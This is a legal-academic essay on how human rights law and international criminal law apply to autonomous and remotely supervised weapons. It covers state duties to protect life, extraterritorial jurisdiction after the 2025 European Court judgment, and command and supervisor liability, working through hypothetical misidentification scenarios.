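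The European Court of Human Rights held in *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998) that a family in this position must prove that the authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of a real and immediate risk to the life of one or more identified people from a third party's criminal acts. The family must also prove that the authorities failed to take measures within their powers that, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid the risk.

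"Ought to have known" means constructive knowledge is enough. The British government wanted the Court to require gross negligence or wilful disregard of the duty, but the Court thought that too rigid for a right this basic. Stoyanova notes in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* that the Court has consistently tied positive obligations, the Convention's duties to act, to what the authorities knew or ought to have known.

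The words "at the time" require a court to ask what the police knew or should have known at each stage, because in hindsight every incident before a shooting looks like a warning. In *Re Officer L* (2007), the House of Lords held that a "real" risk is one with objective support and an "immediate" risk is one that is present and continuing, so the danger need not be seconds away.

The Court also said that the duty must not place "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities. It mentioned the unpredictability of human conduct, the need to set priorities with limited resources, and the rights of suspects.

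The Osmans lost by seventeen votes to three, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Osman v. United Kingdom*. They argued that the police could have searched Paget-Lewis's home, had him detained under mental health law or looked harder for him when he disappeared. The Court answered that the police had reason to respect the presumption of innocence, and that nobody could say these steps would have worked. That second reason sets a higher bar for claimants than the test itself, which requires only that measures "might have been expected" to work. In *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a child abuse case, the Court required only that the missing measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome.

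Some of the reasons the police in *Osman* were found not to have breached the duty to protect life would not help a unit in charge of a weapon. A machine has no presumption of innocence, and grounding it infringes nobody's liberty. Engineers can also measure how often software makes a given mistake, whereas no one could have measured how likely Paget-Lewis was to attack. The unit could still reasonably cite limited resources and competing dangers, particularly if the weapon is protecting people from an attack.

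The Court has since relaxed the requirement of an identified victim, which could otherwise be a serious obstacle because a supervisor seldom knows the name of anyone the weapon might hit. In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), in which prisoners on leave had murdered a passer-by, the Court accepted that a state may owe protection to society in general, although it found that Italy had not breached that duty. It found a breach in *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), which concerned the 2004 siege of a school in Beslan that left more than 330 people dead. The Russian authorities had known for days that terrorists planned to attack a school in the area at the start of term, but they neither guarded the schools properly nor warned the public.

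The duty begins earlier for dangerous activities. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned of the danger. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the Court held that states must regulate the licensing, operation, safety and supervision of such activities, and must make those in charge take practical precautions. The Court has not yet decided whether operating a weapon that selects its own targets is such an activity, but it would be strange to exclude it when running a rubbish tip is included.

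### Judging the whole operation

The day before Paget-Lewis fired, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA. The authorities believed that the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by remote control. In fact, all three were unarmed and carried no detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the state itself had done the killing, so the main question was whether the force was lawful. Article 2 of the Convention permits lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, or to quell a riot. The Court held that this rule covers unintended as well as intentional killing. It also held that judges must examine how the authorities planned and controlled the operation, as well as the actions of the people who fired.

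The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot, and it did not find that their own actions breached Article 2. It still found the United Kingdom in breach. According to LawTeacher's *McCann and Others v UK*, this was because the authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar and had not considered that the intelligence about a remote control might be wrong. The Court also criticised the soldiers' reflex of shooting to kill, which it traced to their instructions. Their superiors had presented a series of working hypotheses to them as certainties, which made the shooting almost unavoidable.

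The vote was ten to nine. In *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom Joint Dissenting Opinion*, the dissenting judges Ryssdal, Bernhardt and colleagues (1995) warned against hindsight. They thought the authorities had reason not to arrest the suspects at the border, where there might have been too little evidence to hold them. They disagreed largely with how the majority judged the facts. The Court has since examined the planning of military operations in the same way. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), it found a breach because Russian forces had dropped heavy unguided bombs on a Chechen village full of civilians.

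### Software that confuses two kinds of people

Suppose that during a terrorist alert a police unit patrols a city centre with an armed drone that fires at anyone its software classes as a gunman, unless a supervisor vetoes the shot. Police may not be allowed to use such a weapon at all, for the reasons the ICRC gives. The unit has a test report showing that the software mistakes two in every hundred people carrying long tools for gunmen with rifles. If two hundred workers with such tools cross the area in a day, the software will wrongly flag about four of them. If it also correctly flags one real gunman, about four of its five alerts will be false.

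The knowledge requirement in *Osman* is easily met because the unit has the report. If only the manufacturer had it, a court would ask whether a competent police force would have requested it. The risk is real because the error has been measured and workers with tools are common, and it becomes immediate once the drone is armed over streets where they are present. Nobody can name the four people in advance, but they belong to an easily described group. The unit need not perfect the software, but it could ground the drone, keep it away from building sites, or require an officer to confirm from a second camera that the object is a weapon before any shot.

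Under *McCann*, what the supervisor was told matters. If the screen shows the word "armed" and nobody has mentioned the error rate, the supervisor is in the same position as the soldiers in Gibraltar, who were told that a guess was a fact. The supervisor may honestly believe that the man with the drill is about to shoot, and so may have done nothing wrong. The state would still have to explain why its planners did not allow for an error they knew about.

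The closest precedent for an army in wartime, which has more latitude to use lethal force, is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile fired from separatist territory in eastern Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, killing all 298 people on board. The Court attributed the firing to Russia, which had supplied the launcher. A Buk launcher normally works with a command post and a separate search radar, but this one operated without either. Its own radar could identify only its own side's military aircraft as friends and labelled all other aircraft, including airliners, as foes.

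The crew most likely thought they were shooting at a military aircraft. The Court did not decide whether an honest and reasonable mistake would have excused the attack under humanitarian law, a question on which Pacholska disagrees with other scholars. It did not need to, because Russia had offered no evidence that anyone had tried to check the target. Using the launcher alone, with no other means of identification, breached the rules on distinction and precautions.

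The Court also applied *Osman*, finding that Russia knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to all civilians flying over the area. The Dutch government listed steps that Russia could have taken, such as closing its own airspace near the border, bringing in air traffic controllers, telling Ukraine about the launcher or warning airlines. The Court called these the very minimum and found that Russia had taken none of them. *Osman* concerned a third party's crimes, but here the danger came from a weapon for which the state itself was responsible. The Court said the circumstances were exceptional, but the same reasoning fits any state that deploys a weapon it knows cannot tell civilians from fighters.

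The Court's reasoning fits less neatly when the weapon can usually recognise civilians. The Buk's radar had no way to recognise an airliner, while the software in the example is right about 98 of every hundred workers. That difference matters, and a defence ministry would call it decisive. But the Court objected that nothing else made up for the radar's limitation, and an army with imperfect software also has to show what makes up for the errors. A supervisor with a clear picture and enough time might do so, but one who sees only the software's label cannot, because the label itself may be wrong.

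### Control of territory, power over a person, and impact

In these treaties, "jurisdiction" means a relationship between a state and a person that obliges the state to respect that person's rights. It normally covers everyone on the state's territory. There are three competing tests for whether it covers someone outside that territory.

The first test is control of territory. A state must secure the full range of Convention rights in any foreign area that it effectively controls, whether through its army or through a local administration that depends on it. The downing of MH17 met this test because Russia controlled the area from which the missile came and the airspace above it. But remote weapons are most useful over ground that the attacker does not hold, where this test gives no protection.

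Under the test of physical power over a person, a state's agents bring someone within its jurisdiction by taking them into custody or, in some cases, by killing them at close quarters. The state then owes that person only the rights relevant to their situation. The main dispute at the European Court of Human Rights is whether a state can exert this kind of power with a missile or a drone.

The UN Human Rights Committee's impact test is the widest. Under its *General comment No. 36 (2018) on article 6 of the International Covenant*, a state has jurisdiction over everyone whose enjoyment of the right to life is subject to its power or effective control. This includes people outside any territory the state controls if its military or other activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The civilians on the bus in the earlier example would qualify, even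 though no soldier of the attacking state was ever near them. Committee members Christof Heyns and Yuval Shany confirmed in Just Security's *Human Life National Security QA* that this goes further than the European Court's approach, and added that the Committee had already applied the idea to American drone strikes in 2014.

The Committee also says that States must use due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private persons, though they need not take on disproportionate burdens. A State can breach the right to life even if nobody dies. States must ensure that activities on their territory with a direct and foreseeable impact on life abroad respect that right. These activities would seem to include running a relay station such as Ramstein. The Committee requires strict independent testing of police weapons meant to be less lethal, such as Tasers and rubber bullets.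 Autonomous weapons are designed to kill, so they should arguably be tested at least as strictly.

The UN Human Rights Committee generally does not regard killing in armed conflict as arbitrary if it complies with humanitarian law. States should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, how they identify targets and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. For an autonomous weapon, that would presumably mean disclosing at least which kinds of people and objects the software selects.

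In paragraph 65, the Committee says that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, including who is legally responsible for their use. It says states should not develop and put them into operation unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other relevant law. This is not a ban, but it puts the burden of proof on the state before deployment rather than on a family after a death. The Committee does not say who must establish conformity, or by what evidence. It also does not say whether a supervisor supplies the missing judgment, though one with only two seconds to veto can hardly do so.

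### The European Court from 2001 to 2025

In April 1999 a NATO missile hit the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the relatives' case in *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others* (2001). It held that jurisdiction is mainly territorial and that being hit by the missile did not by itself bring the victims within the states' jurisdiction. The Court later explained that Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which defines who is protected, does not admit a "cause and effect" notion of jurisdiction.

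*Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011) concerned Iraqis killed by British troops in and around Basra in 2003. Britain was an occupying power and had taken over some of the normal work of government there, including security, so the Court held that Britain had jurisdiction over the people its soldiers killed during security operations. In *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014), the Court reached a similar result for a man shot at a checkpoint under Dutch command, even though the Netherlands was not an occupying power.

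In *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, about the five-day war of August 2008, the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that the active hostilities fell outside Russia's jurisdiction, according to its press release on the judgment (2021). It reasoned that where armies fight for control of an area "in a context of chaos", neither controls the area or the individuals in it. Just Security's *Georgia v Russia jurisdiction chaos and conflict* called this a bald assertion. The Court also had practical motives. A passage that Völkerrechtsblog quotes refers to the large number of alleged victims and contested incidents and to the mass of evidence. These factors make a case difficult to decide, but they have little bearing on whether the people under fire had rights.

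Eight months later, in *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found jurisdiction over a single killing. Two men had poisoned Alexander Litvinenko, a Russian defector, with radioactive polonium in London in 2006. A commentary on Just Security had found that the murder fitted none of the categories in *Al-Skeini*. But the Court held that, although Litvinenko was free to walk about London, the poisoners exercised "physical power and control over his life in a situation of proximate targeting", because they knew the poison would kill him and he could do nothing to escape.

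A targeted killing by a piloted drone has much in common with the killing in *Carter*. The pilot has picked out one person, may watch them for hours and can decide whether they live. An autonomous weapon that selects a victim from a class fits less well, because the Court stressed that Litvinenko was not an accidental victim of the operation, whereas a worker whom the software mistakes for a gunman is one. The word "proximate" also makes it harder to rely on *Carter*, unless it refers to the directness of the killing rather than to distance.

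### What the 2025 judgment changed

On 9 July 2025 the Court ruled on Russia's attacks across Ukraine, including in areas Russia did not control. Blackstone Chambers notes that the judges were unanimous on jurisdiction. They found the attacks extensive, strategically planned and "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". By planning and carrying them out to take and keep Ukrainian territory, Russia had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people affected. Those people were therefore within its jurisdiction.

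JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* (2025) calls this the judgment's most consequential innovation. Strasbourg Observers (2025) describes chaos as now a temporary exception that depends on the facts, rather than a general exemption for combat. The residents of a town struck remotely can therefore have Convention rights against an attacker that has never set foot there. The Court also found that Russia's attacks breached both its duty not to kill unlawfully and its duty to protect life, so preventive duties can apply beyond the front line too.

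A long-range strike is a poor example of chaos, because someone has chosen the search area and loaded the target classes before launch, often in a quiet room far from the fighting. The Czech Republic, Lithuania and Poland, which intervened in the case, made a similar point about guided missiles and attacks far from the front.

Still, the ruling is narrow. It rests on *Al-Skeini* and *Jaloud*, where the foreign army had taken on responsibility for security in an area. Russia had not done this in the cities it was bombarding, so the Court relied on Russia's aim of taking control. Protection may therefore depend on the attacker's purpose. If one army bombs a block of flats to annex the city and another does so to destroy a nearby factory and leave, the residents are in the same danger, but only those in the first case clearly benefit from the ruling.

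Germany, Portugal and Spain had asked for roughly this limit, telling the Court that any new exception should depend mainly on whether an attacker aimed to permanently remove another member state's control of its own territory. The judges also relied heavily on the Convention's role in keeping peace in Europe. A family in Yemen or Somalia could not easily use the ruling against a European state, and *Banković* has not been overruled.

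It also does not help with most of the drones that have hit Ukraine, because Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022 and began its mass drone attacks on Ukrainian cities the following month. Russia is still a party to the Covenant, and Ukrainians can complain to the Human Rights Committee. The United States has not accepted the Committee's procedure for individual complaints, so the Committee can criticise American strikes only in its periodic reviews.

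### What objecting states say, and the replies

Russia argued before the European Court that firing a weapon shows a lack of control, since armies shoot to gain ground or kill an enemy they do not yet control. This argument is sound for territory but weak for people. The Human Rights Law Centre, an academic body that intervened in the case, replied that no principled system could distinguish between killing someone with a knife and killing them with a missile. It proposed a rule that a state exercises jurisdiction over anyone its agents kill. The Court has not adopted this rule, which would be hard to reconcile with *Banković*.

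The United Kingdom supported findings against Russia but had a more practical worry, that a wide notion of jurisdiction would also cover lawful operations, such as NATO's defence of an ally. The worry has some basis, because attacking enemy soldiers is not one of the purposes for which Article 2 permits lethal force. The European Court of Human Rights says it reads the Convention in harmony with humanitarian law "so far as possible", but admits that this may sometimes be impossible. States can address this by formally suspending the right to life under Article 15 for "deaths resulting from lawful acts of war". The Covenant causes less difficulty because it prohibits only arbitrary killing.

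Britain answered that states do not invoke Article 15 when they fight abroad, which suggests that they never thought the Convention applied there. Poland replied that Article 15 would be redundant if the Convention did not cover acts of war. That slightly overstates the point, because a state might still need Article 15 for a war on its own soil. But Poland was right that a state's failure to invoke it proves little. A government may choose not to suspend rights because it accepts the Court's scrutiny, or may forget that it can suspend them.

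Britain also argued that there is no gap to fill, since humanitarian law governs the fighting and the International Criminal Court can try offenders. Poland pointed out that humanitarian law has no complaints procedure comparable to the Convention's. This reply is especially strong for autonomous weapons, because when software mistakes workers for gunmen, there may be no criminal to try, and a family without a human rights claim may have no other way to seek redress.

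France argued that bombing and shelling are typical of fighting between armies for control of an area, and so fall outside jurisdiction. It also noted that chaos can exist in the air as well as on the ground. On the British view, chaos makes it hard or impossible for judges to establish what happened. That is sometimes true of street fighting, but a remotely supervised weapon may record what its sensors detected, how the software classified it and whether anyone used the veto. If the state alone has those records and refuses to produce them, the Court can draw inferences against it, as it did over MH17.

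The United States relies on the text of the Covenant, which requires each state to ensure the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". It reads this as requiring both conditions, so a person abroad is not covered even if they are subject to its jurisdiction. This is the more natural reading of the English words. But the Committee has long rejected it, reasoning that it would let a state do to people abroad what it may not do to them at home. The ICJ also held in 2004 that the Covenant applies when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory. Neither ruling settles whether a strike alone is an exercise of jurisdiction, and the impact test remains contested.

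Some objections have more force against a duty to protect people than against a duty not to kill them, since a state cannot police a city that another government runs. But a state can take most of the precautions for a remote weapon in places it does control, such as the test range, the headquarters and the room where the supervisor sits. The Geneva Academy, another intervener, suggested on similar grounds that the Court could separate the duty to plan and control an operation from the rest of the right to life, as it already does with the duty to investigate. The state would then owe that duty even if it did not control the place where the weapon struck. The Court did not adopt this approach in 2025, but the approach would suit remote weapons better than a test based on the attacker's territorial ambitions.

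## When a supervisor or commander should have known

A state can lose a case under the *Osman* test because of something its officials should have known, but a criminal court trying an official usually requires proof of what the official actually knew or intended. The main exception is that international law can punish superiors for their subordinates' crimes even if the superiors did not know about them. Some lawyers hope to use this exception against commanders whose autonomous weapons kill civilians, although states designed it for people who command other people.

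### From intent to "should have known"

Most of the rules come from two treaties. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, mainly covers wars between states. It binds more than 170 states, including Russia and China but not the United States or Israel, and lists "grave breaches" that every party must punish as crimes. The Rome Statute of 1998 set up the International Criminal Court (ICC) and has about 120 parties. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined, but the Court can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory. A supervisor in Nevada could therefore, in principle, be tried in The Hague over a strike in a member country.

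Intent in the ordinary sense is the strictest standard. It covers someone who programs a weapon to attack civilians, or who wants civilians dead and so lets the weapon hit them. Such conduct is punishable under both treaties.

Knowledge that harm is almost certain is slightly easier to prove. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Spadaro (2023) notes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the ICC's Appeals Chamber has read these words as requiring virtual certainty. A commander who knows that a munition will almost certainly hit a civilian bus meets that test, but one who thinks there is a one in ten chance probably does not.

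The Protocol punishes people who attack civilians "wilfully", and recklessness is enough to meet that standard. The ICRC's commentary applies the word to someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen, but not to ordinary carelessness. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) reports that international tribunals have taken a similar view, though scholars still debate it. The Protocol also requires that the attack kill or seriously injure someone, whereas at the ICC, directing an attack at civilians can be a crime even if it misses.

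These three standards apply to anyone who carries out an attack, from a supervisor to a general. Two looser standards apply only to superiors. Under Article 86(2) of the Protocol, superiors are liable if they had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they did not do everything feasible to stop it. Under Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known".

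Article 28 makes civilian superiors harder to convict than military commanders, because the court must find that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. The civilian head of an intelligence agency's drone programme might therefore avoid conviction where a colonel in the same job would not, unless the court found that the civilian was effectively acting as a military commander.

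### What a commander has to find out

The two standards for military superiors differ on whether a superior can be criminally liable for not knowing about crimes when nothing had yet raised suspicion. The Yugoslavia tribunal addressed this question in the *Čelebići* case, named after a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. The tribunal's statute made superiors liable if they "had reason to know" of crimes. The prosecution argued that this included superiors who knew nothing because they had neglected their duty to find out.

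The Appeals Chamber disagreed in February 2001. It held that the superior must have had information available that would have put them on notice. The information could be quite general, and the superior need not have read it. The Chamber gave the example of a commander who has heard that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or that they had been drinking before a mission. The equivalent here might be a report to a commander that a weapon's supervisor dismisses every alert within a second.

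ICC judges went further in 2009, when they confirmed the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) explains that the judges read "should have known" as a duty to actively find out what one's troops are doing, whether or not any information has reached the superior. Under this reading, negligence is enough to hold a superior responsible. The reading remains largely untested, because the judges at Bemba's trial found that he actually knew of the crimes, so they did not need to rely on it.

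A munition's maker may be the only one with a test report showing that the munition confuses buses with troop carriers. *Čelebići* would probably protect a commander who never asked for the report, but under Article 28(a), a court could ask whether a competent commander would have asked for it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that commanders often lack technical expertise, but Buchan and Tsagourias do not accept that as an excuse. They expect a commander to learn a weapon's limits, check what it reports, and install available updates that would make it more accurate. In their view, a commander who does all this and still reaches a reasonable but wrong conclusion is not liable.

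This asks a lot of an officer with many weapons to manage. Bo and colleagues reply, sensibly, that nobody in an army can know everything, and that users may assume the people who tested a weapon did their job. They also suggest that weapons manuals and legal reviews can help show what a user knew. For example, a commander who uses a munition in a city after the manual warned against it will find it hard to claim not to have known the risk.

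### Bemba and the distant commander

A superior who knows about a crime is not guilty if they did what they reasonably could. In October 2002, Bemba sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion, while he stayed mostly in Congo. His soldiers murdered, raped and pillaged. The ICC convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years, but the Appeals Chamber acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two.

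The majority held that a commander must take only the measures that are necessary and reasonable in the circumstances, not every conceivable measure. Judges must identify what the commander could have done at the time, rather than list ideal measures in hindsight. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties Bemba faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country, including the limits on his power to investigate there. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

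This may protect someone who commands a weapon from another continent less than it first appears to. Bemba was far from his subordinates, whereas the commander of a remotely supervised weapon may be far only from the victims, with the supervisor down the corridor. Investigating a burnt-out bus behind enemy lines is difficult, but the commander can easily read the weapon's logs, replace the supervisor, shrink the search area or ground the remaining munitions. A court that followed the Bemba appeal would have no trouble naming these measures.

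Distance would be a better defence if the supervisor worked at an ally's base under an ally's orders. Having little time to intervene would also strengthen the defence, but it would not excuse a commander's earlier decision that left too little time.

### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Superior responsibility would be much more powerful if the weapon counted as the subordinate. A court could then convict the commander based on what they should have known, without proof that any human meant to attack civilians.

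Buchan and Tsagourias argue for this by comparing weapons to soldiers. Their article is about cyber weapons, but much of it also applies to a loitering munition. A weapon, like a soldier, operates within an organised system of command. The commander can give it orders, confine it to an area, monitor it and withdraw it. Courts have treated similar powers over soldiers as signs of "effective control", meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes.

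The paper concedes that this control can be doubtful if a weapon acts too fast to supervise or loses contact with its commander. Its example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges from inside a network with no internet connection. The paper also accepts that a commander is not responsible for a weapon that pursues a goal outside its orders. Its proposal therefore works best for closely supervised weapons and worst for the highly independent ones that cause most of the concern.

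A weapon cannot intend anything, so it is hard to see how it could commit the crime that the commander failed to prevent. According to Spadaro, Buchan and Tsagourias think it is enough that the weapon attacked civilians, just as a commander may be liable for a soldier who commits an atrocity but has an excuse such as mental incapacity. They also see superior responsibility as punishment for the commander's own neglect, and cite the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgment in *Halilović* (2005) in support.

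Spadaro rejects the analogy between autonomous weapons and subordinates. She points out that armies withdraw, replace and restrict all kinds of weapons, such as missiles, without calling them subordinates. Other signs of effective control, such as the power to promote or discipline someone, make sense only for people. A commander must also be able to punish subordinates or refer them to a prosecutor, which is impossible with a machine. Nor is a machine like a soldier who has an excuse, because excuses apply to particular soldiers in exceptional circumstances and a machine never has a guilty mind. Spadaro cites research by Verdiesen (2020) in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone, but she rightly says that this does not change the weapon's legal status.

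Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) also concludes that superior responsibility could never apply to a robot's acts, because a robot cannot commit the underlying crime. It argues that even without that obstacle, a commander often could not foresee the robot's act, or prevent it if communications had failed. The organisation uses this argument to support a ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control.

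Spadaro and Human Rights Watch have the better reading of current law. Article 28 refers to crimes that a commander's "forces" commit, and the ICC can try only natural persons. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. That rule may not apply directly to superior responsibility, which is a form of liability rather than a crime, but it would make judges cautious. *Halilović* does not solve the problem, because the tribunal still tied a commander's responsibility to crimes that subordinates had committed.

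But the human supervisor of a remotely supervised weapon is the commander's subordinate, so the commander can be held responsible on a narrower basis. If the supervisor commits a war crime with the weapon, and the commander knew or should have known and did not act, superior responsibility applies in the usual way. Spadaro lists measures such a commander can take, including training supervisors to recognise malfunctions, limiting where and when they use the weapon, and collecting reports on each attack. After a first unlawful strike, the commander might have to take the whole system out of use until engineers have fixed it.

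The commander can be liable by this route only if the supervisor is also guilty. Spadaro argues that if the weapon's autonomy prevents the supervisor from forming the necessary intent, the commander is not liable as a superior either.

### A supervisor who lets an attack run

A supervisor may count as the attacker even when software chose the target. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that whoever uses an autonomous weapon in an attack carries out that attack, even if the weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong people. The same is true of someone who fires a missile that goes astray. On her view, the software's role matters mainly for judging what the user knew or intended.

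This works well for the person who launches the weapon, but a supervisor may gain guilty knowledge only after the launch. Suppose a supervisor launches a munition at noon, reasonably believing that only soldiers are in the area, and at 12:20 sees that it is heading for a bus full of children. The supervisor now has guilty knowledge, but since gaining it has only failed to press a button. If a colleague launched the munition and the supervisor took over at a change of shift, the supervisor did not even perform the launch.

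To convict, a prosecutor may therefore have to rely on liability for an omission. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that the treaties describe unlawful attacks in terms of actions, such as launching or directing them. But Article 86(1) of the Protocol obliges states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so. According to Bo and colleagues, some national laws provide for this, but it is disputed whether customary law does. The drafters of the Rome Statute considered a general rule on omissions but dropped it because they could not agree on its terms.

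An ICC prosecutor might avoid the problem by arguing that a supervisor with a working veto is still "directing" the attack. Gaeta observes that "directing" seems to cover the whole process of deciding on an attack, while "launching" seems limited to the use of violence itself. The argument is attractive if the supervisor had ten minutes and clear information, but weak if they had two seconds.

Marta Bo, who co-wrote the 2022 study with two others, has worked most on this form of liability. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2020), she argued that autonomy makes it difficult to establish what a person foresaw, so she turned to failures to stop the weapon. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), she examined whether such failures could count as war crimes under the Protocol and the Rome Statute.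 The Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law* summarises a condition she attaches, that a treaty on human control should place legal duties to act on individuals and ensure that they can carry them out. Otherwise an army could give a soldier a useless veto in order to have someone to blame.

Bo has also argued that awareness of risk may be enough for guilt, even at the ICC. Gaeta quotes her as saying that the Court must either read "intentionally" attacking civilians to include the most serious kinds of risk-taking, where someone foresees the harm and accepts it, or conclude that most indiscriminate attacks are not crimes under the Rome Statute. For example, a commander might release a munition over a town, knowing that it often cannot tell buses from troop carriers and not caring which it hits. It would be strange if that commander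 were innocent merely because they had no particular wish to kill civilians.

This is a persuasive reason to reform the statute, but it is a weaker guide to what the statute means now, since a defendant can reply that judges should not widen a crime to avoid an unattractive result. Gaeta reads the ICC's official definitions as requiring intent as to both the attack and the civilian status of its victims. ICC judges also said in 2012, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, that Article 30 excludes recklessness. The Court would probably follow the stricter reading today.

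Even the wider reading requires the supervisor to be aware of the risk. People who work with automated systems tend to trust a screen that has always been accurate, and a supervisor who does so may be careless without being reckless.

### One strike in three versions

Suppose two states that have joined both treaties are at war. A commander orders the launch of a loitering munition to search for troop carriers, and a supervisor in the same headquarters has forty seconds to veto its choice of target. The munition hits a bus and kills twelve civilians.

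In the version without a warning, the software has never confused buses with troop carriers in testing, and the picture is too poor to show who is on board. In the version with an ignored alert, the supervisor reads an on-screen warning that the vehicle may be civilian but accepts the risk. In the version with a hidden fault, the commander has a report that two of the last twenty vehicles the software classed as troop carriers were civilian buses. The commander launches anyway and does not tell the supervisor, who sees nothing unusual.

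The table shows who would probably be guilty under each standard. It assumes that a failure to veto can count as an attack.

| Standard | No warning | Ignored alert | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nobody | Nobody, unless the supervisor wanted to hit civilians | Nobody, unless the commander wanted to hit civilians |
| Near-certainty (Rome Statute, Article 30) | Nobody | The supervisor, but only if it was practically certain that the passengers were civilians | Probably nobody, if there was a single launch |
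| Recklessness (Protocol, Article 85) | Nobody | The supervisor | The commander, as the attacker |
| Information in hand (Protocol, Article 86(2)) | Nobody | The commander too, if reports showed that the supervisor ignored alerts | Nobody, because the supervisor committed no crime |
| "Should have known" (Rome Statute, Article 28(a)) | Nobody | The commander too, if proper checks would have revealed the habit, but only if the supervisor is guilty under Article 30 | Nobody, because the supervisor committed no crime |

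In the example of the ignored alert, the commander is more likely to be liable under the Protocol than under the Rome Statute, even though the Statute's "should have known" test sounds harsher. The Statute is stricter with commanders because it can punish them for failing to ask questions. But a commander is liable as a superior only if the supervisor committed a crime, and the Statute has a stricter standard for that crime. The Protocol requires more proof of what the commander had been told, but recklessness is enough for the supervisor's crime.

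The supervisor and the commander would both be cleared if the supervisor had been looking at another screen and never saw the alert. That would be negligence, and neither treaty makes a negligent attack a war crime. If the supervisor did knowingly risk the passengers' lives, a commander who had no reason to expect the crime can still become liable afterwards. Once the commander learns of it, he or she must punish the supervisor or refer the matter to someone who can.

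The hidden fault has the most uncomfortable result, because a commander who keeps the report secret also keeps the supervisor innocent and so escapes superior responsibility. Spadaro expects a first malfunction to put both the superior and the subordinate on notice, but the subordinate has notice only if someone tells them. The prosecutor would have to charge the commander as the attacker. This is possible because Gaeta counts the commander who decides to use a weapon among its users, and the Rome Statute recognizes that a person can commit a crime through someone innocent. But the prosecutor must then prove the commander's own intent or recklessness.

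Recklessness is easy to show here, but near-certainty depends on whether one assesses each strike separately or all of them together. If one in ten of the software's "troop carriers" is a bus, a single strike has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a bus. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* strikes hits a bus is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 65 per cent for ten strikes and more than 98 per cent for forty. A commander who sends out forty munitions can therefore be almost sure that at least one will hit a bus, without knowing which one.

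A prosecutor might argue that this is near-certainty under Article 30. The defence would answer that each strike is a separate attack with a low risk, and that any general fighting a long war can be sure some shells will go astray. The comparison is not quite fair, because here the munition aims at the bus itself. Still, the defence would probably win, because Article 30 applies to the particular crime charged.

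If Buchan and Tsagourias were right that the weapon can be a subordinate, the commander's possession of the report would satisfy both looser standards. Their proposal would make the biggest difference at the ICC, because the Protocol's recklessness standard already covers this commander.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers discussed cases like the strike without a warning long before armies had such munitions. Gaeta credits Andreas Matthias with first raising the problem in 2004. Matthias argued that machines which learn from their surroundings will inevitably make mistakes for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, and that society must either accept this or stop using the machines. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that it is unfair to blame programmers or commanders for choices they could neither predict nor control, and that it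 makes no sense to punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths.

Lawyers took up the argument, and it is still popular. In *War Torts*, Rebecca Crootof writes that nobody is directly liable for a violation that no one intended or recklessly caused. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) says that victims have no remedy through criminal law.

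The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks the problem is exaggerated. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, his objection rests on a comparison with human mistakes. The comparison works for the strike without a warning. If a gunner had honestly and reasonably mistaken the bus for a troop carrier, nobody would have committed a war crime either. It would be odd to call it a gap every time criminal law acquits someone who did nothing wrong.

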